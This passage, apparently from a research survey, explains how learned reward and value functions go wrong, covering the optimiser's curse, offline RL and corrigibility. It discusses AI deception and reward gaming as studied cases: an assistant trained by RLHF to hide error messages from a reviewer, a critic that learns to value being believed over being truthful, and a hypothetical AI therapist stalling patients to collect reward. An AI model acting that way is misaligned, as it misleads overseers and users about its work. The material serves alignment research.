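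Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0. From there the agent can try to reach an intermediate state, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. The intermediate state has a reward of −1, and the agent can either stay there or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state. The best policy is always to move. An extended version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), gives the average reward of this policy per step:

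ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, the average reward is about 1.12. Marklund and colleagues define a state's value as the total amount by which rewards from that state onward exceed this average. If the common state's value is set to 0, the intermediate state has a value of about 16.8 and the goal about 18.9. The intermediate state has the lowest reward of the three but a high value, because the goal is one step away.

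Now suppose that the reward model returns a blend of reward and value:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

At β = 0.15, the intermediate state gets about 1.66 instead of −1, so an agent that stays there collects about 1.66 per step. Always moving averages only about 1.26 by the same measure, because the agent then spends fifteen of every seventeen steps in the common state. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. With these numbers, staying becomes the better choice once β passes about 0.13. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of blending, however slight, the agent will get stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough.

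A reward model can learn value as well as reward because of how people compare short clips of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also count what they expect to happen after the clip ends. If two one-step clips begin in the same state, the reward for that state cancels out, and a person's choice depends only on the value of the states in which the clips end. The usual method then treats this value as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With this learned reward, the agent in the three-state example with ε = 1/15 gets stuck for any M above about 1.08. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

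In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives a simple example of such a choice. A robot on a grid earns a reward only when it reaches a treasure. A person shown two clips that both end before the robot gets there will still prefer the one in which it walks towards the treasure. A real example comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which an agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, while its learned reward remained high. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward.

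They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. A reward model trained on transcripts of their sessions might reward each short success, and a cured patient would provide no more of these successes. The AI therapist could then get the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever. In all these cases the agent can rarely return to the true goal but can stay at, or keep repeating, a step towards it. But the proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real reward models contain an exact blend of reward and value.

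Developers can reward progress without creating this trap. They give each state s a number Φ(s), called a potential, and add a bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent gains the bonus when it climbs the ladder and loses it if it climbs down, and staying at the top earns nothing extra. Over a whole course of action, the bonuses cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Researchers call this potential shaping. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed another remedy, which is to learn a reward function and a value function together from people's choices, so that the value function, not the reward function, can account for expectations about the future.

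Experts who rate a building policy today by how they expect it to turn out are also giving a value estimate. If the critic adds up these ratings year after year, it counts the same future many times. MONA avoids this because it credits each step only with the approval given to that step. In the three-state example, an overseer who judged each move by the value of the state it led to would rate moving to the goal at 18.9 and staying in the intermediate state for another step at 16.8, so the agent would move to the goal.

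### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Even if people never confuse reward with value, their feedback may not determine the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much a learner could discover about the reward function from unlimited data, assuming a finite Markov decision process and a correct model of how the data depend on the reward. The reward function is partially identifiable if several different functions would produce exactly the same data.

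Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose people compare complete courses of action and make mistakes more often when the returns are close. The frequency of their mistakes then shows how much the returns differ. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward function except for potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach. Neither affects which policy is best. Most other kinds of data are also enough to find the best policy in the environment they came from. Comparisons without mistakes are an exception, because they show which course is better but not by how much, and the size of the difference matters when outcomes depend on chance.

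The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. If the agent can reach transitions it could not reach before, the data contain nothing about their rewards. The learned values there depend mostly on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some functions that fit the data over others.

A much smaller change can cause the same problem. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and the data show only the action's expected reward, which is 1. The rewards for A and B could be 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or −9 and 11. In a new environment where A has a probability of 0.9, the expected reward would then be 1, 1.8 or −7, and other pairs could give any other value. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds for all data that can be calculated from the Q-function, including expert demonstrations. Wherever the probabilities differ between the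 two environments, such data place no limit on the expected reward in the new one. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on which outcome occurs. Even a critic that gave the exact value of every action in training would therefore not determine the expected reward under slightly different probabilities.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if the data cannot rule out potential shaping, they cannot guarantee that the learned reward will work with a different discount factor γ, even one very close to the original. The shaping bonuses cancel only at the γ used to calculate them. If a developer learns a reward at γ = 0.9 and uses it at 0.99, each later state s leaves a term proportional to −0.09Φ(s). Φ can be arbitrarily large, so these terms can outweigh the true reward. This matters for long-term decisions, where developers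 may want the agent to look further ahead than the people who supplied the data. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls partial identifiability the main obstacle to wider uses of reward learning.

### When people see only part of what happened

The results on comparisons assume that people see everything the agent does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and formalises the report-writing problem. In its example, an assistant installs software and a person sees only the log. The assistant can use a command that hides error messages, and RLHF will teach it to do so if the person is not suspicious enough of a log without errors.

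Ordinary RLHF treats the person's judgement as a judgement of what really happened, so the reward model learns how good things look, as V_2 does. Lang and colleagues prove that if the learned policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the learned policy makes the person overestimate its results more than the best policy would, gives up real return to avoid being underestimated, or both. Giving up return in this way is like a doctoral student spending the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

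Even if developers correctly account for what the person believes, feedback may not determine the return for each behaviour. Suppose a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used the hiding command, and the person thinks both equally likely. Feedback on that log fixes only the average of the returns with and without the command. If the average is 5, the two returns could be 5 and 5, 0 and 10, or 10 and 0. A reward model that assigns 10 to using the command will encourage the assistant to use it.

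Lang and colleagues state this in general form. Let G list the true return of every possible course of events, and let the matrix B contain the probability that the person assigns to each one after each observation. Feedback depends only on the averages BG. If BG′ = 0, then G and G + G′ produce identical feedback, so no learning method can tell them apart without further assumptions. The same holds for adding a constant, but that does not affect the choice of policy. The G′ that satisfy BG′ = 0 and that some reward function could produce make up what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. Unlike potential shaping, the ambiguity can change which policy is best, and the loss can be arbitrarily large.

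In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the beliefs of the person giving feedback found it in three of the four, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors because the feedback did not determine the relevant rewards.

The ambiguity can also disappear. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that people judge by features, such as truth and clarity, and that a rating is the sum of fixed weights for the features a person believes are present. Suppose a reader believes two reports and gives 3 to the clear one and 2 to the unclear one. Truth must then be worth 2 and clarity 1. A reader who believed a clear but false forecast would still give it 3, but a system with the correct weights and facts would value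 it at 1. If every report in training had been either clear and true or unclear and false, the ratings would determine only the sum of the two weights. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity vanishes if people's beliefs vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

This would select V_1 over V_2 without anyone having to rate a false claim correctly. But developers would have to know what the reader believes, and the system would have to work out for itself whether the forecast is true. Lang and Forré also assume that the weights exist, even if people cannot state them. The method could therefore help a reader who is missing facts, but not one who has no settled view about which computer programs are worth running, because there would be no weights to recover.

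### From small errors to large losses

The ambiguity results show which reward functions fit the data, but not how much an agent loses by acting on the wrong one. The usual measure of this loss is regret, the best policy's return minus the return of the agent's policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. In training the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner gets almost as much return as looking for the cheese.

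They call a maze distinguishing if a policy that is best for the wrong goal can lose more than some amount C of the true return there. In all other mazes, every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training and δ their share afterwards. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no greater than ε, one of these policies pursues the wrong goal perfectly after training and has a regret, or shortfall from the best average return, of more than δC. For example, with α = ε = 0.01, δ = 0.9 and C = 0.8, a policy could fall at most 0.01 short of the best average return in training and more than 0.72 short afterwards.

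The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training against an adversary avoids the problem. The adversary keeps choosing the mazes in which the agent has the most regret, so a mouse that ignores the cheese soon meets mazes with the cheese elsewhere. A policy within ε of the best possible result against this adversary has regret of at most ε in any later mixture of the same mazes. In their experiments, practical versions of this training were more robust than training on random mazes, though they did not always work.

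The guarantee requires that the agent can train on distinguishing cases and that the reward in those cases is correct. Developers can produce any number of persuasive thirty-year forecasts, but nobody can label the false ones for the adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these rare cases, and leave the problem to future work.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* gives a bound that connects regret with matching. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers a language model that trains on a learned reward r in place of the true reward h, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Regret here is measured on the true reward after subtracting the penalty. If the set of candidate reward functions includes r, h and every blend of its members, then

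regret ≤ (k/2) × C(ρ) × variance of (h − r) over ρ

Here ρ is the distribution of cases used to fit the learned reward, and a larger k means a weaker penalty. The variance measures how far r differs from h, ignoring any constant difference, which would not change the policy. The coverage factor C(ρ) is large if policies based on r, h or a blend of the two often produce cases that are rare in ρ. With k = 2 and a variance of 0.001, the regret is at most 0.01 if C(ρ) is 10, but could be as high as 1 if C(ρ) is 1,000.

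The cases that matter also change during training, because the learned reward changes what the model writes. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore argues for judging a reward model by the true reward of the policy it produces, as well as by its prediction error on the original data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, even when no new cases are involved, a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can raise the true reward more slowly than one that gets many pairs wrong. This result is about the speed of training and is separate from the coverage factor, which concerns where the training data came from.

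If ρ contains only claims that readers could check, and the assistant then writes thirty-year forecasts, C(ρ) has no upper limit. The bound then puts no limit on the loss, even if the variance on checked claims is tiny. The actual loss may still be small, depending on how the learned function extends from the checked claims to the forecasts.

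## What determines how a value function extends to new cases

If a critic was trained only on rewards from checkable claims, the value it gives to a thirty-year forecast depends on which functions its network learns easily, which concepts the world model contains, what the network learned earlier, and the order of the agent's experiences.

### Ease of learning, starting weights and order

Suppose the report-writing assistant's critic is a weighted sum of truth t and belief b:

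V = w_t t + w_b b

Since t = b throughout training, any two weights that add up to 1 predict every rating. If both weights start at 0, each update raises them equally, and training ends with both at 0.5. A false claim that the reader believes then has a value of 0.5, halfway between its values under V_1, which counts only truth, and V_2, which counts only belief.

If the world model represents belief twice as strongly, the critic receives 2b instead of b. Each update then moves the weight on belief twice as far as the weight on truth, and training ends at 0.4 for belief and 0.2 for truth. The critic now gives the false claim 0.8 and a true claim that the reader doubts 0.2. The ratings are the same, but the critic is much closer to V_2 because belief was easier to learn.

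Earlier training can completely determine how the critic extends to new cases. If the critic receives t and b at equal strength but starts with a weight of 1 on truth and 0 on belief, it predicts every rating correctly from the first claim onward. There is no error to correct, so it keeps V_1. If the starting weights were reversed, it would keep V_2. Real networks build their own inputs through many layers, and nobody can yet calculate how they will extrapolate as we can here.

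The order of the claims doesn't affect where training ends in this example, but order can matter a great deal when an agent chooses its own experiences. Suppose plan A always earns 0.6, while plan B earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The agent starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each plan, then replaces it with the plan's average reward so far. If it tries B first and earns 0, its estimate for B falls to 0. An agent that always picks the plan with the higher estimate will never try B again, although B is better on average. Byrnes describes a similar problem in people who fear spiders. The thought of a spider sets off a bodily alarm, the brain treats the alarm as a sign of danger, and thousands of harmless garden spiders may not correct the fear.

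Machine-learning researchers often expect a preference for simple functions to help with new cases. For example, a network that has found the simple rule for addition will get new sums right. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that this preference helps good values generalise much less than it helps abilities generalise. It also denies that the main obstacle is overfitting that leaves the AI confused about what its supervisors want. The example of truth and belief is consistent with this. V_2 is no more complicated than V_1, and checking more claims will not expose it in the way that more sums will expose a wrong rule for addition.

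### Whether a critic would learn to value honesty

Simon Skade, who writes as Towards_Keeperhood, worked through a fuller version of this problem in January 2026. He imagines a chatbot with an actor, a critic and a world model that predicts how the user will respond. People rate the chatbot's replies on how helpful, harmless and honest they are. The critic starts untrained, but it can read the world model's internal state, including its representations of the facts and the user.

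Early in training, the critic might rely on a crude signal, such as whether the user is about to write "great" or "awesome". Later, it can use more complicated signals. Skade then considers how the critic could score honesty. A reply is honest if it matches what the system believes, so the critic needs a comparison between the text and the world model's beliefs. The world model has probably made this comparison already, because it has to predict users' reactions, and users often react badly to falsehoods. The critic only has to use the result. Since people give low ratings to falsehoods they notice, the comparison helps to predict reward, and the critic may learn to lower its score when the text and the beliefs differ.

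But people don't notice every falsehood. When a false reply gets a high rating, the critic's prediction is too low, and the update weakens the penalty for dishonesty. When a user mistakes an honest reply for a false one and marks it down, the update also weakens the link between honesty and reward.

The world model needs to represent what the user believes in order to predict the user's response, and it has probably compared the text with those beliefs too. A critic that uses this comparison avoids both mistakes, predicts the ratings better than one that uses the honesty signal, and is about as complex. Skade concludes that this rival signal would displace the honesty signal, or that the critic might never learn the honesty signal at all. He warns that a real critic would be messier and would probably have no separate component for honesty.

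A few mistaken ratings are enough to shift a critic's weight from truth to belief. In the earlier weighted sum, truth and belief each start with a weight of 0.5, and the reader rates claims by belief. If 1 per cent of claims are now false but believed and another 1 per cent are true but doubted, a critic that used only truth would mispredict 2 per cent of the ratings, while one that used only belief would mispredict none. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on truth halves about every 690 claims on average and is below 0.01 after 5,000. Correct ratings don't restore it, because both critics predict them.

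In the previous example, readers made no mistakes, so the rewards fitted a value function that tracks the truth as well as one that tracks what readers believe. When readers do make mistakes, their rewards fit only the one that tracks belief. Modelling the reader's beliefs, as Lang and Forré propose, could avoid this.

Better tools for catching lies would reduce the mistakes, but Skade expects the problem to return in other forms even if people judged honesty perfectly. A sufficiently capable system could learn to get a particular person's approval in ways that nobody had thought to check. Other descriptions of what developers want have the same problem. For example, "do what the user wants" presumably means what the user would like if they knew all the consequences. That is harder to compute than whether they will like the reply, and it predicts their rating less well.

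In 2020, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested more hopefully that a model of human values might be simpler than a detailed model of how people collected the data. Adding noise could then keep the system from learning those details, leaving it with the values. Byrnes doubts that the intended function is the simpler one in cases like honesty. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of the other person's beliefs. He expects a system to learn the second one first, because the other person gets visibly annoyed when they catch it misleading them.

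Skade's argument is about a critic that learns only from ratings. He says current language models are different because they begin by imitating human text, which he thinks contributes a good deal to their mostly decent behaviour.

### Natural abstractions

The critic in Skade's example could use truth or belief only because the world model already represented both, so it matters whether an AI's world model contains the concepts that people care about. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which it credits to Wentworth. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most details but keeps what is useful for prediction. The hypothesis is that some abstractions are natural, meaning that many different kinds of mind will arrive at them. "Tree" is a plausible example. A mind could do without the concept by tracking every particle in a forest, but it would need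 vastly more computation to make the same predictions.

"Abstractions are not Natural" disputes the natural abstraction hypothesis, with much the same argument as critics who say that abstractions depend on the observer. Even temperature, a favourite example of a natural abstraction, requires someone to choose which details of the molecules to average over. Concepts of value may depend on the observer more than most. Skade thinks that love and laughter could be hard to learn for a mind without the brain circuits behind them, and that kindness, helpfulness and honour may be less natural than they seem to us. An AI might also have concepts that people lack, just as a physics student today has a concept of voltage that someone from five centuries ago would not understand.

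Even if the hypothesis is true, it applies mainly to the world model, which has to predict the environment and therefore the structure that minds are supposed to converge on. The critic has to predict the reward signal. Truth and belief may both be natural abstractions, and a world model that contains both doesn't determine which one the critic will value. Similarly, the agent in the maze learned to reach red objects instead of doors, even though "red" and "door" are both ordinary human concepts and the agent understood its surroundings well enough to navigate.

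Shared concepts still help, because a critic can hardly learn to value something that the world model doesn't represent. Experiments with embedding models and large language models support this, as models with more human-like representations learned people's values faster and more safely. If the needed concept is missing, the critic has to piece together a substitute from whatever else predicts reward. Skade imagines a chatbot with such a critic gaining enormous power. It might fill the universe with something like text conversations that vaguely resemble people solving problems together, because its critic scores these higher than anything a person would choose.

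### When the system's concepts change

Features of a concept that occur together in training can also occur separately later. When an assistant is helpful, for example, the person usually gets what they asked for, is glad of it afterwards, ends up better off and has not been pressured. Byrnes gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which might make the person much happier but would go against everything they stand for. A critic that has attached value to helpfulness must then weigh features that were never separated in its training, the same problem as with truth and belief. Extending a concept to cases like this is called concept extrapolation.

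The change can go deeper when a system's new understanding replaces the concepts in which its values were expressed. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a mind takes the world to contain. Byrnes illustrates it with a story in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). A demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on as many of their genes as possible, so she gives them drives such as hunger and a taste for sugar. Suppose people later replace their DNA with an artificial molecule that never causes cancer. Ev may be delighted if she wanted people to pass on genes made of anything at all, or horrified if she wanted them to pass on DNA. Either wish would have led her to the same design, because she had never thought of genes made of anything but DNA.

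In May 2026 Byrnes applied this to concepts that many researchers hope to build into AI. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* starts from the difference between advice and manipulation. A corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down, must not disable its off switch or talk its supervisor out of wanting to use it. But an AI that explains anything important will change what people want. Byrnes argues that we distinguish good influence from bad using a mistaken picture of free will, in which a decision is really someone's own if it began with them and nothing else caused it. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the act back to Bob's will. The better a system can predict people, the less use it has for this picture, because it can identify the causes of every decision, including those nobody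 manipulated.

People manage with many false intuitions. For example, the moon seems to follow us as we walk at night, but engineers can still plan lunar missions because, as Byrnes points out, their calculations don't use that intuition. He fears that an advanced AI would likewise plan with its accurate model of people, without using the concept of manipulation. Or it might keep the word but change what it covers, much as people who become good at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership.

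Byrnes considers several replacements and finds none that works. One would compare what a person wants after talking to the AI with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but this counts giving someone true information as interference. Another would make the AI indifferent to what people end up wanting. He thinks such an AI could not teach anyone a difficult idea, since a good teacher notices when a student is confused and plans how to clear up the confusion.

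One commenter on the post argued that a precise concept of non-manipulation probably exists. He reasoned that an intelligent system solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the others for its own purpose, the system would never finish anything complicated, so capable minds must have some way of preventing this. Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't have separate parts like this. He gave the example of someone drying a wool sweater before an evening out, who won't use the hottest setting because looking nice stays at the back of their mind throughout. The commenter answered that people do lose sight of the larger goal quite often. He also admitted that his argument doesn't say what the concept is, so developers can't use it to build the concept into a system.

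Byrnes does not rule out that some other concept survives every change of understanding. But he knows of none that a powerful AI could safely pursue single-mindedly while also being useful against other, dangerous AIs.

### Pointing the system at people's judgement

Developers could direct the critic to people's own judgement instead of giving it a finished concept. The world model already predicts how people think, so the system could use it to predict how a person would evaluate a plan, then use that prediction as the plan's value. This would be much simpler than listing everything people care about, and the predicted judgement could change with the situation.

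Only some of the judgements a person might give are suitable to predict. People have urges they would rather not have, and an AI that served these might produce irresistible films instead of what people want on reflection. An AI could also change a person until they were easy to please. And people can be wrong about their own values, as many who accepted slavery might have discovered if they had thought about it longer.

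For questions that nobody understands yet, the system would have to predict what people would think if they knew more and had reflected longer. There are many ways to extrapolate a person's views like this, and they may give different results. The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act where the extrapolations agree, both for each person and across humanity, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. The idea remains a sketch, and it doesn't determine what the AI should do when the extrapolations disagree. For example, a person asked whether an AI should run programs that simulate happy lives might approve after ten years of studying the brain but refuse after ten years of studying ethics.

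Byrnes asks whether the result of unlimited reflection is well defined, since a person given endless time might go mad. He also says he has no idea what reward function or training would lead an AI to adopt such an abstract aim. The honesty problem arises again in such training, because "what this person would conclude on reflection" and "what this person will say when asked to rate me" agree in most training cases, and where they differ, the second predicts the rating better.

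### Pretraining and the dispute over new cases

Developers rarely train a reward model from scratch. They usually start with a language model that has already learned to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and add a small layer that turns its internal state into a score. In the simplest case,

V(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the list of numbers by which the network represents case x, and w holds the weights of the new layer. If only w changes in training, two cases that the network represents identically must get the same score, whatever the ratings were. A new case also gets a score close to that of cases which pretraining has placed near it, unless the weights are very large. Pretraining thus does for a reward model what the strength of the inputs and the starting weights did in the example of truth and belief.

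In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that an AI's good values are likely to extend to new situations further than its abilities will. He was answering Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who claim the opposite. They reason that false beliefs get corrected when predictions based on them fail, but nothing comparable corrects a bad value. Millidge replies that a reward model is often only a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a language model that is far harder to train. People also write about their values constantly, so a model that learns from their text picks up these values with little extra training. He adds that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Byrnes, summarising the case, says he has no idea how to create a super-plague but is firmly against anyone doing so.

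The small size of the layer is weaker evidence than it looks. The layer can be small because the large network beneath it does most of the computation, which shows that ratings are easy to predict from a pretrained network's output in cases like those people rated. A model that has learned from text what people value has also learned what fools them, so the ratings still have to single out what people value.

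Byrnes worries about concept extrapolation even though language models usually give sensible answers when asked whether a strange science-fiction scenario is an example of human flourishing. He argues that such scenarios are not new cases, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so the model learned from similar questions. A truly new case would be more like the present day as seen by an ancient Egyptian.

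Byrnes also thinks that our own use of such concepts misleads us about how well they extend to new cases. "Human flourishing" is partly another way of saying "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they imagine it from several sides and apply the term if it feels good to them. The concept always appears to extend correctly because their own reactions determine what counts as correct. An AI that has learned the concept but lacks human reactions can only compare the new case with its stored associations. Byrnes expects some of its mistakes to look surprisingly blatant to us.

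Millidge replied in the comments that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions from pretraining and from later training on written principles. He sees no clear reason why this could not give an AI decent social instincts, and he would rather have the world ruled by a being with the morals of Claude Opus than by a person picked at random. He also thinks that much of morality comes from culture and argument rather than innate reactions. For most of history, hardly anyone objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. The utilitarian idea that everyone's suffering counts had very few adherents before the eighteenth century, but some people now feel it strongly because they have lived with it for long enough.

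Byrnes replied that this made him suspect he had been thinking about the illusion in the wrong way. He agreed that current language models are basically fine, mainly because they imitate human text. But he expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence, and later systems not to imitate human text at all. He also doubts that culture can replace innate reactions, because movements for compassion draw on a feeling people already have, and nobody has started a movement about something people have no feeling about, such as whether trees should have an even number of leaves.

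Their disagreement is therefore partly about which systems will matter. A reward model built on a language model has most of the advantages that Millidge describes, while Skade's critic, which starts from scratch, has none of them. Pretraining probably gives the reward model a reasonable view of whether lower rents in thirty years would be good, and the harder part of judging a building policy is predicting the rents. People disagree in their writing about whether to run programs that might be conscious, so the model has learned several answers to that question.

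Millidge accepts that pretraining will not cover every case, and doubts that people themselves handle truly new cases well. An ancient Egyptian, for example, would be dismayed that we do not worship Ra. We might say that the Egyptian would agree with us after enough reflection, but we would say this whether or not it was true. The only general remedy Millidge could suggest was to freeze both the values and the concepts they rest on, which would prevent a system from revising its understanding of the things it values.

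## How planning finds a value function's errors

Pretraining may give a critic sensible values for most unfamiliar plans, but a planning agent carries out the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highest either because it is good or because the critic overrates it. Suppose all plans are worth about the same, and a critic with a mean squared error of only 0.001 overrates one plan in every 1,000 by 1. The agent will choose an overrated plan whenever it considers one. This happens about 1 per cent of the time if it considers ten random plans, and about 63 per cent of the time if it uses the same critic to consider 1,000.

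### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose an agent compares several plans that are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

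| Plans compared | Average estimate for the best-looking plan | Its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

The figures for three and ten plans come from Smith and Winkler, and the figure for 1,000 follows from the approximations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The average for n plans is at most √(2 ln n), so it grows slowly and is still below 5.3 for a million plans.

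*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also covers plans of unequal value. Let i be the plan with the highest estimate and j the plan that is truly best. Plan i's estimate is at least as high as plan j's, and its true value is no higher. So the error for i, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the error for j. The error for j averages zero, so the error for i averages zero or more.

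Choosing a plan with an inflated estimate is not always a bad choice. In the table, every plan is worth the same, so the agent loses nothing by choosing an overestimated one. If the true values also varied, with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 plans would have an estimate of about 4.58 and a true value of about 2.29. The agent would get half of what it expected, but far more than a random plan would typically give.

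The agent chooses worse plans when the critic is less reliable about some plans than others. Suppose the agent knows that a familiar plan is worth 1, and is also considering ten unfamiliar plans that are worth 0, but the critic's estimates of those ten have independent standard normal errors. The agent will pick an unfamiliar plan 82 per cent of the time. With 1,000 unfamiliar plans, it will almost certainly pick one.

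Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with what one expected beforehand. Suppose the values of plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an unfamiliar plan is estimated at 1.5, with an error standard deviation of 2, its adjusted estimate is 1.5/(1 + 4) = 0.3. A familiar plan estimated at 1, with an error standard deviation of 0.1, is adjusted only to 0.99, so it now ranks first. This removes the optimizer's curse if the assumed distributions are right, but Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get those distributions. For thirty-year forecasts of building policy, nobody has the outcomes needed to measure how wrong the critic usually is.

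The table also assumes independent errors, but a critic's errors will not be independent, because it calculates all its values with the same parameters. Smith and Winkler show the effect with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time. If the errors always agree, it is too high only half the time, and there is no bias on average. A thousand slight variations on one plan therefore inflate the highest estimate much less than a thousand unrelated plans would. But shared errors can also make overrated options easier to find. A critic that scores claims by whether readers believe them overrates every persuasive false claim, so the agent does not have to search through many.

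### Errors that spread through bootstrapping

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as a human operator's past decisions, and cannot try anything itself. When it updates its value for an action, it uses the target

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action its own policy would take in the next state, s′. The records contain the reward r and the state s′, but perhaps no case in which anyone took a′ there.

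Suppose the only recorded action in s′ is worth 0.5 and the critic values it correctly. The critic also assigns values to ten untried actions that are truly worth 0, the highest at 1.54. If the step into s′ earns no reward and γ is 0.9, the training target for that step is 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39, when it should be 0.45. The target for the step before that is about 1.25. The records may contain thousands of correctly rewarded examples of both steps, but their values are still wrong because the critic overestimates an action that nobody took. In a task that never ends, the errors can also accumulate. If choosing the highest estimate adds 0.1 at every step, the total error reaches 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99.

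Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this extrapolation error and demonstrated it with a simulated hopping robot. They trained a standard actor-critic agent offline on three sets of records. The first came from an agent that added a lot of random noise to its actions, so the records covered a wide variety of situations. The second was another agent's experience, which the offline agent learned from while the other agent was still collecting it. The third came from an expert.

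In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. In the second case both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, but the offline agent still did worse in every trial. With the expert's records, it soon abandoned the expert's actions for others that its critic overvalued. An agent that could act in the environment would have tried those actions, received low rewards and corrected its estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimation can help such an agent by leading it to try actions it knows little about. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing offline methods also did worse in Atari games than the policy that had supplied the data. The methods that did best also had stable value estimates.

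An agent that advises on building policy is in much the same position with regard to long-run effects, even though it keeps acting.

### Conservative estimates and their cost

Fujimoto and colleagues address this by keeping the agent close to its data. One network generates actions like those in the data, another adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one the critic rates highest. They also train two critics and use the lower estimate in each update, which reduces the value of states where the two disagree. They prove that, in a finite deterministic environment, a simple version of the method does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any state in the data.

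This protection also makes the agent reject good plans that are unlike the data. Developers can be less strict and subtract from each plan's estimated value a penalty that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. The right size of penalty depends on how many plans the agent considers. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 0.5, and the estimates for unfamiliar plans have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 and get a penalty of 2. If the agent considers ten unfamiliar plans that are all worth 0, the highest score is 1.54 − 2 = −0.46 on average, so the agent usually stays with the familiar plan. If it considers 1,000, the highest score is 3.24 − 2 = 1.24 on average, so it usually picks a worthless plan. A penalty of 4 would prevent most of these mistakes, but the agent would then reject an unfamiliar plan truly worth 3 about 93 per cent of the time.

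The agent also needs a way to measure its uncertainty. Developers often train several critics and measure how much their scores differ, but critics trained on the same rewards can have the same errors. If they all score claims by whether people believe them rather than by whether they are true, their scores for a persuasive false claim will be similar, and the claim will receive no penalty for uncertainty.

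### Over-optimising a reward model

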